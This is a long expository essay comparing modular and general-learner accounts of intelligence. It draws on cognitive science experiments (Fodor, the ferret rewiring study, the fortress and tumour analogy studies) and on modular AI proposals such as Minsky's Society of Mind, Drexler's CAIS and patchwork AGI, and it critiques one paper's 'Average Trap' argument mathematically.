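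The network that learned modular addition and Llama 3 are somewhat similar. Each of the addition network's five frequencies leaves some wrong answers nearly as plausible as the right one, and only their sum clearly favours the right answer. We call this network's method a rule because one formula describes all five parts and each part applies to every input. The neurons in Llama 3 have no such common formula, and each applies to only some inputs. The difference between a rule and a set of heuristics is therefore partly one of degree.

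Researchers can still look for evidence of either, most simply by testing a network on inputs beyond the range of its training data. A person who knows column addition also makes mistakes with long numbers, but their accuracy falls gradually as the numbers get longer. Someone who gets 99% of digits right will get a ten-digit answer completely right about 90% of the time, and a 20-digit answer about 82% of the time. A similar decline in a network's accuracy would suggest that it is carrying out a rule imperfectly, whereas a sudden collapse just beyond the training range would suggest heuristics.

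Damaging the network also provides evidence. Removing one heuristic should mainly affect the inputs it covers, as it did in Llama 3, while removing part of a general mechanism should affect nearly all inputs. Researchers can also enlarge the domain and count how many new parts the network needs. To handle totals of up to 17,016, the network that uses remainders would need nearly 69,000 entries, but column addition would need nothing new. Counting new parts is a way to measure the contrast that Krakauer and colleagues draw between doing "more with less" and doing "more with more".

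Vafa and colleagues' method is the most relevant to general intelligence, because it measures what a network can reuse in a new task. In Othello, networks that scored higher on the probe were also better at learning new facts about the board, such as which player had more pieces. But all of these tasks involved the same game. To show that knowledge is shared between distant domains, researchers would need to find a part of a network that does the same job in both, so that removing it harms performance in both. Nikankin and colleagues found that more than half of the important neurons for each arithmetic operation also mattered for another operation, but operations such as addition and subtraction are closely related. The induction heads described earlier are a better candidate, although what they do is very simple.

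## Whether human minds are general learners or collections of modules

Evidence about human minds is less direct than evidence about trained networks, where researchers can delete a frequency and measure how much the error rises. It comes from illusions, brain damage, surgery on animals, test scores and puzzles. It still matters because both sides of the dispute cite people as their example.

### Fodor's modules

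The modern debate began with the philosopher Jerry Fodor's 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*, which listed nine features of a mental module. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Modularity of Mind* (2009), a system counts as a module in his sense if it has most of these features to an appreciable degree.

The most important feature of a module is encapsulation, which means that it can use only its input and its own store of information, and nothing else the person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines end in arrowheads, which point outward on one line and inward on the other, and the second line looks longer. It still looks longer to someone who has just measured both with a ruler, so the knowledge that they are equal does not seem to reach the visual system.

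Encapsulation helps explain several of the other features. A system that consults little information can be fast, and Fodor's examples take half a second or less. People who repeat speech as they hear it lag by about a quarter of a second, or one syllable. Modules also run automatically, which is why English speakers cannot hear English as mere noise. Their outputs are simple, so a visual module might identify a dog or a chair but not a proton. People are conscious of these outputs but not of the steps that produce them. The remaining features are a narrow subject matter, a fixed place in the brain, a characteristic way of breaking down and a regular timetable of development. For example, children in all cultures say their first single words at about 12 months.

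Fodor thought that perception and language were modular but that central thought, which forms beliefs and makes plans, was not. One reason is that anything a person knows might be relevant to a new belief. Someone who hears a noise in the attic may think of the weather forecast, the age of the roof and a neighbour's missing cat. The other reason is that the support for a belief depends partly on how it fits with all the person's other beliefs, such as whether it makes the whole set simpler. An encapsulated system could not form beliefs in this way, because it has no access to most of what the person knows.

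Fodor believed that the human mind has a general part, but he could not explain how it works. He thought that the more widely a mental process draws on what a person knows, the less anyone understands it.

Later evidence suggests that even perception is less separate than Fodor claimed. People who see one flash while hearing two beeps often report two flashes, although a module that handled only vision would not be expected to respond to sound. Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer illusion also differs between cultures, and some hunter-gatherers in the Kalahari are nearly immune to it. This suggests that childhood experience shapes the visual system. A system can be partly learned in this way and still be encapsulated, since an adult's beliefs cannot correct the illusion.

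### A mind made only of modules

The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby, who helped found evolutionary psychology, extended modularity to the whole mind. Their view, known as massive modularity, is that evolution built separate programs for problems our ancestors faced repeatedly, such as finding food, choosing mates and detecting cheats. In *Origins of domain specificity* (1994), they argue that a learner with no built-in content could not have solved these problems.

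A purely general learner would have too many possibilities to consider. If an animal has ten options at each of ten steps, it can choose from ten billion sequences of actions, and trying one every second would take more than 300 years. A specialised program can rule out nearly all of these sequences in advance.

The learner would also have no general measure of success. An animal does well to favour relatives when sharing food, but not when choosing a mate. Natural selection has a single standard, the number of surviving descendants, but an animal can't use it as feedback. The harm done by inbreeding, for example, appears in the next generation, too late for the parents to learn from it. Tooby and Cosmides (2000) compare the mind to a carpenter's toolbox and advise researchers to ask what counted as success for each type of problem.

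In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, Tooby (2015) applies this view to AI. His law is that "a program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others". He concludes that there is no master algorithm for general intelligence, and that intelligence grows by combining many different "idiot savants".

The argument about possibilities is correct for a learner that assumes nothing, and it is similar to the no-free-lunch theorems. But a learner can have an inductive bias without being specialised for one domain. A preference for short descriptions rules out a huge number of possibilities in both chess and physics. Tooby's law is also too strong if it means that every gain brings a loss elsewhere. Language models that first trained on cellular automata became better at predicting web text, code and mathematics.

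The argument about success is better, but it only shows that an animal needs several goals. It could be born with separate signals for pain, hunger and sweetness and still learn from all of them in the same way. The procedure that learned both Go and chess likewise worked with a different definition of winning in each game. A learner can also measure its success in any domain by checking whether its predictions came true. But an animal can't work out what to want from accurate predictions alone, so some of its goals have to come from elsewhere.

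The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Richard Samuels's related objection that, even if specialised knowledge makes problems easier, a few general devices could draw on a library of specialised programs. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argued that a mind can think in a reasonable time only if each part lacks access to some of the information held elsewhere. Samuels replies that a part can have access to everything without searching all of it, just as someone can use a library of a million books and read only three.

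Another argument for massive modularity is that evolution can improve one module without disturbing the rest. Separate parts would make this easier, but many biological traits do not evolve independently. The development of two lungs, for example, depends on the same processes that make the rest of the body symmetrical. Limits on how brains develop also seem to prevent evolution from enlarging one area independently of the others.

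Supporters of massive modularity have since weakened the definition of a module. *Modularity in cognition* (Barrett and Kurzban, 2006) defines modules by their specialised functions and does not require them to be automatic or encapsulated. Carruthers also gives up encapsulation, and eventually the requirement that a module have a narrow subject matter. These changes make the theory easier to defend but remove much of its conflict with general learning, since a module's function could then be to learn new domains. Fodor objected that a mind made only of narrow modules would still need something less narrow to assign problems to them.

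### The brain as a universal learner

The opposite view, the universal learning hypothesis, is that people learn all their significant mental procedures. Its supporters accept that some things are innate, including the learning machinery, a system of rewards, the rough layout of the brain and a few simple circuits. For example, infants are born with basic reactions to taste, but experience changes these enough that many adults enjoy coffee and beer.

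The best-known evidence comes from a 2000 study of ferrets, in which Sharma and colleagues redirected nerve fibres from the eyes so that their signals reached the auditory cortex, which normally processes sound. The auditory cortex developed cells that respond to edges at particular angles, like those in the visual cortex. The ferrets could also use it to see, although not as well as animals with normal wiring.

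Some blind people find their way by making clicks and listening to the echoes. Brain scans published by Thaler and colleagues in 2011 showed that they process the echoes largely in regions sighted people use for vision. Other blind people have learned to use a device that turns camera images into patterns of stimulation on the tongue, giving them a crude form of sight. Evolution cannot have prepared a module for a camera connected to the tongue, so this is a small example of people coping with an unforeseen kind of input.

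Supporters also point out that genes hold limited information. The human genome has about three billion letters, each worth two bits, for a total of six billion bits. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons, or about 16,000 for every bit, so the genome can't specify an adult brain connection by connection. But this is weaker evidence against innate modules than it looks, because specialised programs can be short. A tenth of the genome could hold 600 programs of a million bits each.

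The ferret study is strong evidence that a region's own innate circuits do not determine what it does, but it doesn't show that one procedure can learn everything. Sight, hearing and touch all involve patterns that change over space and time, so a region that can switch between them might still be unsuited to, say, grammar. Supporters of the hypothesis also cite the success of deep learning, and AI has made far more progress since 2015 than most of them could have expected. That progress shows that general learning procedures can work, but not that the brain uses one.

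### Face blindness and reading

Substantial evidence also supports specialised brain regions. The same functions appear in much the same places in nearly everyone, and often in other species. Damage to a small area can have a very specific effect. Some people with prosopagnosia, or face blindness, cannot recognise familiar faces but have otherwise normal cognition. And many newborn mammals can do complicated things, such as standing and following their mothers, before they have had much chance to learn.

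Defenders of universal learning reply that an ability's location in the brain could depend on wiring. The main visual area, for example, may be where it is because fibres carrying signals from the eyes end there. They add that brain damage would impair a learned ability as much as an innate one, just as damage to a computer affects whatever programs are stored on it.

In literate adults, an area on the lower left side of the brain responds strongly to written words. It is in roughly the same place in different people, and damage to it can leave them able to speak and write but hardly able to read. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and until recently most people could not read, so evolution cannot have produced a module for reading. A consistent location and a specific deficit are therefore not enough to show that a module is innate.

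Face blindness from birth is harder to explain. If any part of the cortex could learn to recognise faces, another region should be able to take over, particularly in a child who sees faces all day. The rewired ferrets' auditory cortex also never became as good at vision as normal visual cortex, though the surgery may have caused some of the shortfall. Both results would make sense if regions were innately better suited to some functions but not limited to them.

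Brain scans also suggest that few regions have only one function. The area that responds most to faces is also involved in recognising cars and birds. Broca's area, which researchers once thought was dedicated to producing speech, also helps people recognise actions and imagine movements. Findings like these led the cognitive scientist Michael Anderson to argue that most regions, even fairly small ones, are used in tasks from several domains.

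*The Generalist Brain Module* (Kvalsund and Lepperød, 2025) reviews a theory that would explain both the specialisation and the flexibility. In the 1970s the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the cortex consists of many small columns of neurons with nearly the same structure. On this theory, each column starts as a generalist and specialises according to the signals it receives. Researchers still disagree about how alike the columns are, and some doubt that the columns have any particular function. If the theory is right, though, the brain uses a general procedure to learn specialised modules, which is the middle position between a single compact process and a fixed ensemble.

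The universal learning hypothesis leads to a similar position. Its supporters think the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, learn to control which regions of the cortex pass information to which others. With 100 regions, there are 10,000 possible routes, counting those from a region back to itself. On this account, the adult brain has modules and a system for routing information between them, and it has learned how to use both.

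### What hard tasks have in common

Some brain regions appear to have a general function. Parts of the frontal and parietal lobes become more active when a task gets harder, whether the task is arithmetic, remembering locations or ignoring a distracting word. The neuroscientist John Duncan named these regions the multiple-demand network. Damage there tends to reduce patients' ability to solve unfamiliar problems more than a similar amount of damage elsewhere.

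Scans show that the same regions are active in different tasks, but not that they compute the same thing in each, so it is too early to call this network the general part of the mind that Fodor described. Its regions might contain patterns that apply across domains, or they might track the current goal and direct specialised regions that do most of the processing. Either function would be general, but only the first would mean that knowledge is shared between domains.

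In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, which he explained by a single general ability he called *g*. Later researchers found positive correlations among nearly all mental tests. A statistical factor can summarise these correlations very well, but this does not establish that one ability causes them.

In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed an explanation called mutualism, in which separate abilities help each other to grow. For example, a larger vocabulary makes it easier to follow explanations in mathematics, and practice with mathematics may improve the reasoning needed to understand difficult texts. In a simple version with two abilities, their final levels are

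x₁ = K₁ + mx₂ and x₂ = K₂ + mx₁.

K₁ and K₂ are the levels that a person would reach if the abilities did not interact, and m measures how much each ability helps the other. Suppose K₁ and K₂ are uncorrelated and vary equally between people. The correlation between the final levels is then

r = 2m / (1 + m²).

If m = 0.2, the correlation is about 0.38, even though the model contains no general ability. If m = 0, it is zero.

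Mutualism therefore removes the need for *g*, but in this model the correlation between abilities comes entirely from transfer between them, so it is a poor argument for isolated modules. Such modules could still produce positive correlations if something else affected all of them, such as health, sleep or quality of schooling. Several of these causes could operate together, and we cannot tell from correlations alone how much each contributes.

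A more basic limit of this evidence is that correlations describe differences between people, while the dispute is mainly about what people have in common. Suppose everyone had the same capacity to learn new domains and differed only in how much they had practised each one. If practice in one domain were unrelated to practice in another, test scores from different domains would not correlate, even though everyone would be a general learner.

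### The fortress and the tumour

Researchers can study shared patterns directly by teaching people a solution in one domain and seeing whether they use it in another. In the classic experiments, reported in *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) asked students how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, while weaker rays would harm neither.

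The best solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong only where they meet. In an earlier study by the psychologist Karl Duncker, only two of 42 people thought of this, and both had help from the experimenter.

Some of Gick and Holyoak's students read a story about a general attacking a fortress before they saw the problem. Mines on every road would explode under a large force but not under a small group, so the general divides the army into small groups that take different roads and arrive at the same time. The story has nothing to do with medicine, but the doctor faces the same problem and can solve it the same way.

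In the first experiment, all ten students who read the story and were told to use it as a hint found the solution that uses several rays, compared with none of the ten who read no story. The other experiments varied how closely the story matched the problem, whether students had to recall the story, and whether they were told it might help. The table includes partial solutions.

| What students read first | Hint to use it | Students who found the solution |
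|---|---|---|
| No story | No | 8% of 50 |
| A story about a parade, with the same solution to a different problem | Yes | 49% of 45 |
| The fortress story | Yes | 76% of 47 |
| The fortress story, memorised with two unrelated stories | Yes | 92% of 12 |
| The fortress story, memorised with two unrelated stories | No | 20% of 15 |
| The fortress story, memorised alone | No | 41% of 17 |

The difference between 92% and 20% cannot be due to memory, because both groups had learned the same stories and remembered about the same amount of the fortress story (32 and 34 of its 43 points). The hint did not say which story was useful or how it related to the tumour. The students without a hint had the pattern they needed and could probably have used it, but most did not notice that it was relevant. Gick and Holyoak suspect that only one of the 15 noticed the analogy and applied it successfully.

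In another experiment, some students had to solve the general's problem themselves. The instructions then encouraged them to use their earlier answers on the doctor's problem. Nine (41%) of the 22 who had thought of dividing the army solved it, compared with three of the other 23. Even with this encouragement, finding a solution in one domain evidently did not guarantee that students would recognise its use in another.

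The groups were small, and every experiment used the same medical problem. Gick and Holyoak warn against generalising too far. Still, later research supports the main finding. *Reviving inert knowledge* (Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2009) reports that people sometimes make such connections without help, but that surface similarities, such as similar characters and settings, appear to prompt most memories of earlier situations. A doctor treating a tumour is therefore more likely to remember another patient than a story about a fortress.

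People are more likely to transfer an idea to a new problem after comparing several examples of it. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) describe a procedure in which people read the fortress story and one about a fire chief who has a ring of people throw buckets of water on a blaze at the same moment. They then write down what the stories have in common. The better they describe the shared idea, the more likely they are to use it on the tumour problem. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that comparison makes a common structure easier to notice, and people may remember it as an abstract pattern, particularly if it has a name. It cites evidence of this in children and adults. Baxter's networks needed several tasks for a similar reason.

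### An archipelago of experts

Kilov uses the radiation problem to argue that people rarely reason in the way that Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell treat as the mark of intelligence. Kilov reports that 35–43% of students who memorised only the fortress story solved the problem without a hint. The top of that range is slightly too high, because it includes two students who solved the problem before reading the story. Without them, 14 of 37 students (38%) found the solution after the story and before any hint, which makes little difference to the argument.

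Kilov's second example is a study in which students learned to use a least common multiple to solve a problem about arranging garden plants. They then tried problems with the same structure about marching bands and packets of cookies. Only 50–68% succeeded, even when they were told which numbers corresponded. The students therefore had trouble adapting the procedure as well as noticing the analogy.

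Experts might be expected to do better, since they understand their subjects more deeply. Kilov collects a range of studies suggesting that their skill is surprisingly narrow:

- Surgeons' skill at one operation does not carry over even to closely related operations.
- Radiologists are no better than other people at finding the hidden character in *Where's Waldo?* pictures.
- Chess experts remember positions from real games far better than beginners do, but lose most of this advantage when the pieces are arranged at random.
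- Expert bridge players find it harder than weaker players to adapt to arbitrary changes in the rules.
- Expert accountants had more trouble than novices in applying a new tax law that replaced an old one.

Kilov concludes that experts seem flexible mainly because they have seen so many cases that few are really new to them. As the standard of performance rises, fewer responses are good enough, so the knowledge behind them has to become more specialised. For example, Magnus Carlsen could beat an ordinary player with any opening, but would have to choose much more carefully against another grandmaster. Kilov therefore imagines artificial general intelligence as an "archipelago of experts", with millions of separate modules and no unifying principles. He argues that such a system should count as intelligent if narrow human expertise counts as intelligence.

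The evidence that expertise is narrow is convincing, although some of it, such as the result with random chess positions, would be expected on any theory. Players can use regularities in real positions to remember them as a few large chunks, but random positions contain very few regularities. Any learner that relied on them, even a general one, would lose its advantage. The bridge players and accountants are better evidence of specialisation, because the new rules were still orderly and the experts' old habits got in their way, an effect called negative transfer.

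Kilov also suggests that scientists who make repeated breakthroughs may mostly be lucky. If 10,000 people each toss a coin 20 times, he writes, about ten will get 15 or more heads. The correct number is about 207, which helps his point because chance produces even more high scores than he thought. But scientists can only get lucky with ideas they actually consider. If most of those ideas were no better than random guesses, ten billion possible sequences of steps would be as much of a problem for a physicist as for Cosmides and Tooby's animal. Kilov accepts that the search for new ideas is often guided, but the archipelago doesn't explain what guides it.

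### What narrow expertise leaves open

People who fail to notice an analogy may still have the shared pattern. In the radiation experiments, a single sentence raised the success rate from 20% to 92%, which suggests that the hard step was finding the relevant pattern among everything else the students knew. A system of modules would have the same difficulty. If the solution to the fortress problem were stored in a military module, a router would still have to identify that module as the relevant one for a question about a tumour.

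Analogies between stories are also only one way to reuse knowledge. To understand the radiation problem, the students had to know that bodies have insides, that rays travel in lines, that damage adds up and that a doctor wants to keep a patient alive. They applied this knowledge, without a hint, to a situation they had probably never considered. Similarly, people can apply their everyday expectations about solid objects to an unfamiliar puzzle game without comparing it aloud with anything else. An experiment that counts only striking analogies will miss this more ordinary transfer.

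Most of the studies that Kilov cites measure how well experts perform soon after they enter a new setting, but not how much practice they need to become competent there. A neurologist may diagnose heart conditions badly, as Kilov reports, but could retrain in cardiology, and would probably need less time than someone who had never studied medicine. A fixed set of modules could explain the bad diagnoses but could not easily explain the retraining.

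Kilov writes that people usually apply abstract ideas in new domains by accumulating knowledge specific to those domains. That is plausible, but people still need a way to acquire that knowledge. The same child could grow up to be a surgeon, an accountant or a bridge champion, and is not born with a module for each. Even if every skill a person acquires is separate, the process that creates new skills works in many domains, including ones that did not exist when human brains evolved. Kilov's archipelago of experts would match people in this respect only if it could also create new experts for itself.

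His argument succeeds against one version of the case for shared patterns, which requires a general intelligence to solve most problems by applying a few deep principles. People do not meet that standard, and it would be odd to demand it of a machine. It remains uncertain whether mastering one domain makes people faster at learning a distant one. Comparing people who have mastered several fields with people who have mastered one would not settle this, since the first group may have been faster learners to begin with. A proper experiment would randomly assign people to spend years becoming experts in different fields, then teach all of them something new.

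## The case for assembling specialised modules

Even if the human mind has a general part, engineers need not copy it. They could build specialised modules one at a time and join them until the system covers every domain people care about. Supporters have developed several versions, which differ in what the modules are, what joins them and how the system gains a skill that none of its modules has.

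### What modules offer an engineer

The main advantages of specialised modules are familiar from ordinary software. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that programmers already build large programs from parts that hide their workings and communicate through fixed interfaces. A team can test such a part thoroughly before release, because it has a specific purpose and does not change while people use it. A translation service, for example, does not need to contain the machinery that trained it.

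Modules are also easy to add or replace. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* gives the example of a medical system that gains a module for a rare disease. The other modules stay as they are, and only the orchestrator, the model that receives each question and assigns the work, has to learn when to call the new module and how to use its answers. Engineers can also update each module on its own schedule, since medical guidelines and software tools change at different speeds. They can often trace a mistake to one module, the orchestrator or a message between them.

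Modules that share no weights cannot cause each other the kind of negative transfer that Yamaguchi and colleagues measured. If engineers retrain the medical module, the legal module's weights don't change, so it behaves as before on the same inputs. But this guarantee covers only individual modules. The system's answers can still change if the orchestrator starts sending legal questions elsewhere, and testing 100 modules one by one leaves all 4,950 pairs untested.

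A modular system can also use less computation per question than a single large network. For example, a system might have 100 modules with 3 billion parameters each, and answer a typical question using two of them and an orchestrator of the same size. It would then use 9 billion parameters, compared with 300 billion for a single network as large as all the modules together. However, it would still have to store every module, and a mixture-of-experts network makes a similar saving within one model. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that the best general models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses often choose cheaper ones that are good enough. Specialised models may remain slightly cheaper even if the price of general models falls substantially.

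### Minsky's Society of Mind

The computer scientist Marvin Minsky developed the best-known modular theory of mind, at first with Seymour Papert at MIT in the 1970s. *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) traces the theory partly to a robot that copied structures made from children's building blocks. The robot needed hundreds of small programs, such as Move, See and Grasp. It could rarely make out an object's shape by vision alone, so it also had to use knowledge about which objects it was likely to see. Minsky and Papert concluded that no single method was enough, even for tasks that look simple.

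Minsky calls the parts of a mind "agents". Each is about as simple as a subroutine in a computer program, and none is intelligent. Intelligence appears only when agents join "in certain very special ways", according to the prologue of Minsky's book (reproduced in Durusau, 2013, *The Society of the Mind*). Much of the theory is about what those ways are.

The most common connector is the K-line, which switches on a particular set of agents. When someone solves a problem, a K-line forms that can reactivate the agents involved, including those that hold memories of false starts, when a similar problem comes up. Agents that represent things in different ways can work together because the K-line does not need to translate messages between them. Recognising an apple, for example, puts the agents for colour, shape and taste into the state that suits each one.

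A society of agents grows partly by adding managers. Suppose a child watches someone pour water from a short, wide glass into a tall, thin one. An agent called Tall indicates that there is now more water, and one called Thin indicates that there is less. Minsky (1988), in *Papert's Principle*, adds a manager that passes on an answer if only one of these agents gives one, but gives no answer if the two conflict. Other agents can then decide, perhaps by recalling that nobody added any water.

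Other kinds of learning in the theory look much less modular. Singh describes one that finds a general description covering several examples, and another that forms an analogy between two representations. Some control signals also make many groups of agents perform the same operation, such as saving their current state to short-term memory. Minsky rejected the idea of a single principle behind all thought, but his society of agents still finds and reuses shared patterns. The theory also has a limited engineering record, and Singh noted in 2003 that few people had tried to implement much of it.

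### A toolbox with spare tools

A related account of human intelligence starts from single-celled organisms. Many of these make far more enzymes than they need in any one environment. Making the surplus takes a lot of resources, but it lets them live in a wider range of places, and it means new chemical pathways can evolve in many ways. On this account, the human brain is general for a similar reason. It has an unusually large set of mental tools, many more than any one task requires, and can connect them in many ways.

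New skills come from new connections. A young brain starts with a great many connections, and practice keeps the useful ones and prunes the rest. Evolution, individual learning and culture all search for good combinations, at very different speeds. This could explain why people use less of the brain as they master a task, and why some manage well after losing a large part of it. It also implies that a brain simulated on a computer could lose at least half of its modules and still do one particular job.

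Spare tools help only if they make useful combinations more common. Suppose a brain tries a billion combinations in random order, one per second. If only one works, finding it takes about 16 years on average. If 1,000 work, finding one takes less than 12 days on average. But extra tools also add combinations that fail, so a larger toolbox could make the search slower. The brain also needs a way to search through combinations that works for any task, and that search procedure is a general learner even if every tool is specialised.

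### Services that develop new services

Drexler imagines a large collection of services instead of one intelligent agent. Each service performs a bounded task, and some coordinate others. A service can have very broad knowledge. A translation service, for example, might translate better if it knew more history, psychology and chemistry. It is narrow only because it applies all this knowledge to one task.

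Drexler calls the complete system Comprehensive AI Services. It gains new abilities through services that develop other services. The development services interpret a client's request, suggest designs, build and test a system, monitor it in use and upgrade it. In his slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) writes, "Automated service development is general intelligence". His proposal is therefore a version of the middle position, in which a general procedure learns specialised modules.

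The set of services can therefore grow to cover unforeseen domains, but the services that develop new modules then have to deal with the difficulty. To build a module for BP35, they would have to work out what counts as success in the game, what data to collect and which existing designs might suit it. Drexler expected people to keep defining much of the search for new designs for some time.

He published the report in January 2019, a month before OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2. At the time, most AI services were separate systems for tasks such as translation and speech recognition. Developers now often provide many services by giving different instructions to one large language model. The services model still describes such a product well, but the services no longer come from separate modules.

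### Patchworks and societies of specialists

Tomašev and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, consider whether general intelligence might arise from many AI agents without anyone planning it. Each agent would fall short of general intelligence but have skills or tools that others lack. Shared protocols would let agents find each other and exchange work, and routers would send each task to a suitable agent. Agents might buy skills from each other in a market. They call the result patchwork AGI and present it as a possibility that safety researchers should prepare for.

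For example, four agents can together produce a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. The first agent delegates tasks to the other three. The second searches for market news and company filings, the third extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, and the fourth analyses the trends by running code. The first agent then writes the summary.

The agents in this example differ mainly in their tools. Tomašev and colleagues note that agents in a group may be copies of one base model. If so, a single copy with all the tools might write the report just as well, though more slowly, and most of the group's competence would come from the shared general model. A patchwork of independently trained specialists would be better evidence for the modular proposal. A patchwork gains new competence from new combinations of agents, so a better orchestrator could make that competence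 appear suddenly. People could also fill gaps by doing narrow tasks for the agents.

*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* proposes that engineers assemble a society of small language models, each specialised in one field. A question about diabetic kidney disease might need models for diabetes, kidneys, the heart and drugs. An orchestrator has to put their work in the right order, since the drug model cannot check a prescription until it has the diagnosis and information on kidney function. The models exchange information through explicit structures such as knowledge graphs, which are networks of facts with labelled links, because these leave less room for misunderstanding than free conversation. A final stage checks the combined answer, for example against clinical guidelines.

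To add a field, engineers collect reliable documents and a few examples of the relations that matter, such as which drug treats which disease. One program extracts a knowledge graph from the documents, and another follows chains of links through it to generate practice questions. The engineers then train a model on these questions. One project made more than 24,000 medical questions, each with worked reasoning. These questions used chains of up to three links, but the trained model could also answer questions that needed up to five.

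This suggests that a specialist can learn pieces of knowledge that it can recombine within its field. However, the project began with an existing language model of 32 billion parameters, so the model did not have to learn language or ordinary reasoning from the medical questions. Someone must also identify the field and supply documents about it, which do not yet exist for a game that has just appeared.

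Supporters often compare such systems with companies, hospitals and research institutes, where specialists achieve together what none could alone. Singh warns against taking this comparison too far in Minsky's case, because people are general-purpose and Minsky's agents are not. A lawyer who joins a hospital can learn what the kidney specialists mean and need from her, but a module trained only on law may not be able to. The success of human institutions is therefore weak evidence that narrow modules can do the same.

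All of these designs need a general component, whether it is a search procedure, a set of development services or a broadly trained orchestrator. Someone who favours them can still disagree with the compact hypothesis about how much of the system's knowledge has to be general.

### The Average Trap

*Position* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues mathematically that a system of specialists learns more efficiently than a single model when tasks are varied. It reports no experiments, so the argument depends on its assumptions. The first part of the argument is that a single model incurs a penalty, called the Average Trap, because it uses the same parameters on every task.

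This is the same conflict as in the earlier example of two tasks that share a weight. Suppose the tasks are equally common, the weight is θ, and the loss is ½(θ − 1)² on task A and ½(θ + 1)² on task B. Two specialists would each reach a loss of 0, but a single model would end up at θ = 0, with a loss of 0.5 on both tasks.

With one adjustable number and any number of tasks, the penalty is approximately

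Σ ½ αₖhₖ(θ − θₖ)²,

where αₖ is the share of examples that come from task k, θₖ is the best setting for that task, and hₖ measures how steeply its loss rises on either side. A task with a steeper loss pulls the compromise towards itself. If the loss on A becomes 2(θ − 1)², the model settles at θ = 0.6, where its loss is 0.32 on A and 1.28 on B.

The penalty disappears if the model receives a signal s, which is 1 for task A and −1 for task B, and uses b + ws in place of θ. The losses are then ½(b + w − 1)² and ½(b − w + 1)². Both are 0 when b = 0 and w = 1, so one model with one set of parameters does as well as the two specialists.

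The proof of the trap fails in this case because it assumes that each task has a single best setting. With two adjustable numbers, every pair on the line b + w = 1 is perfect for task A, and every pair on the line b − w = −1 is perfect for task B. The lines cross, so one pair is perfect for both. Large networks also have many settings that suit any given task. In the next part of their argument, Liao and colleagues assume that the single model is large enough to fit all its training data. Such a model has no training error on any task, so it incurs no penalty on the training examples.

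Liao and colleagues acknowledge that real networks do not satisfy the assumption, but maintain that the conclusion holds whenever the tasks' gradients partly conflict. The same example contradicts this. If b and w both start at 0, the gradients conflict on b, because task A pushes it up and task B pushes it down equally hard. But both tasks push w up, and training continues until w = 1 and neither task has any loss.

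A model may not need a separate signal to identify the task, because the input may be enough. Liao and colleagues define tasks so that their inputs lie in distinct regions of the space of possible inputs, and a legal contract looks very different from a chess position. Sharing one model across tasks does hurt performance when the task can't be identified from the input or the model is too small to treat the tasks differently. Training may also fail to find parameters that suit every task even when they exist, which is one possible reason for the negative transfer that researchers have measured.

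### Dimensions that the data do not use

The second part of the argument compares how quickly the errors of a single model and of K specialists fall as the number of training examples, N, increases. Liao and colleagues give the single model's error as roughly N^(−1/D) and that of the K specialists as roughly K·N^(−1/d). D is how many numbers describe an input, and the intrinsic dimension d is how many are needed to distinguish the inputs that actually occur in a task. For example, photographs of a clock with one hand might have 1,000 pixels each, so D = 1,000, but if they differ only in the angle of the hand, d = 1.

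With D = 20, d = 2, K = 10 and a target error of 0.1, the two formulas give a requirement of 10²⁰ examples for a single model and 10,000 in total for the specialists. Nearly all of this difference comes from using D in one formula and d in the other. But the N^(−1/D) result applies to inputs that fill all D dimensions, and Liao and colleagues themselves define real-world tasks as having inputs that don't.

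A simple learner could store labelled photographs of the clock and give each new one the label of the most similar stored photograph. If it has 360 photographs at evenly spaced angles, a new one is never more than half a degree from its match. With 720, it is never more than a quarter of a degree away. Doubling the data halves the error, as the formula predicts with d = 1. If the formula used D = 1,000 instead, halving the error would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as much data.

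If the same memory also holds photographs of a thermometer, the closest match to a clock photograph is still another clock photograph, so the learner does as well as two specialists with a perfect router, without needing either. The clock photographs form one curve and the thermometer photographs form another, and two curves together are still one-dimensional. Liao and colleagues suggest that a single model's difficulty grows because more tasks occupy more dimensions, but this is true only of the space around the data, not of the data itself.

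This proves that a single learner can take advantage of a low intrinsic dimension, but not that every neural network does. Liao and colleagues' formula for how a transformer's error depends on its size uses d, but they replace it with D for the single model. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* also cites research suggesting that the data a single network needs tend to grow with a task's effective dimension, which can be much smaller than the number of inputs.

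The same paper cites a better case for modules, which applies when the inputs do fill many dimensions but the answer has a modular structure. Suppose an input consists of 20 independent numbers, and the answer is the sum of ten functions that each depend on two of them. Dividing each number's range into ten parts gives 10²⁰ combinations, far too many for a learner that relies on similar examples. But each function has only 100 combinations, or 1,000 for all ten. In controlled tests, networks whose modules match a structure like this can need far fewer examples than ordinary networks.

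That advantage depends on knowing or discovering the right way to divide the problem. The design also differs from the one Liao and colleagues analyse, because every input needs all ten modules and a router that chose only one would get the answer wrong. The modules could also be parts of a single network trained as a whole. The example is therefore good evidence for modular structure inside a learner, but weaker evidence for building the modules separately.

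### Routing and chains of agents

The main comparison treats the router as almost perfect, but Liao and colleagues also estimate the effect of routing mistakes. For a neural router trained on M examples to choose among K specialists, they give an error rate proportional to √(K/M). If the constant is 1, 10,000 examples keep the error rate to about 10% with 100 specialists, but 1,000 specialists require 100,000 examples for the same accuracy. Routers based on decision trees scale better, because their error grows only with the logarithm of K. In the model, a mistake also causes a larger loss when the specialists have less in common. With 100 specialists, choosing the wrong one causes about 90% of the maximum loss.

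Liao and colleagues reply that agents can collect unlimited routing examples by interacting with the world. But a single model could learn from unlimited examples too, and with enough of them both formulas give an error close to zero.

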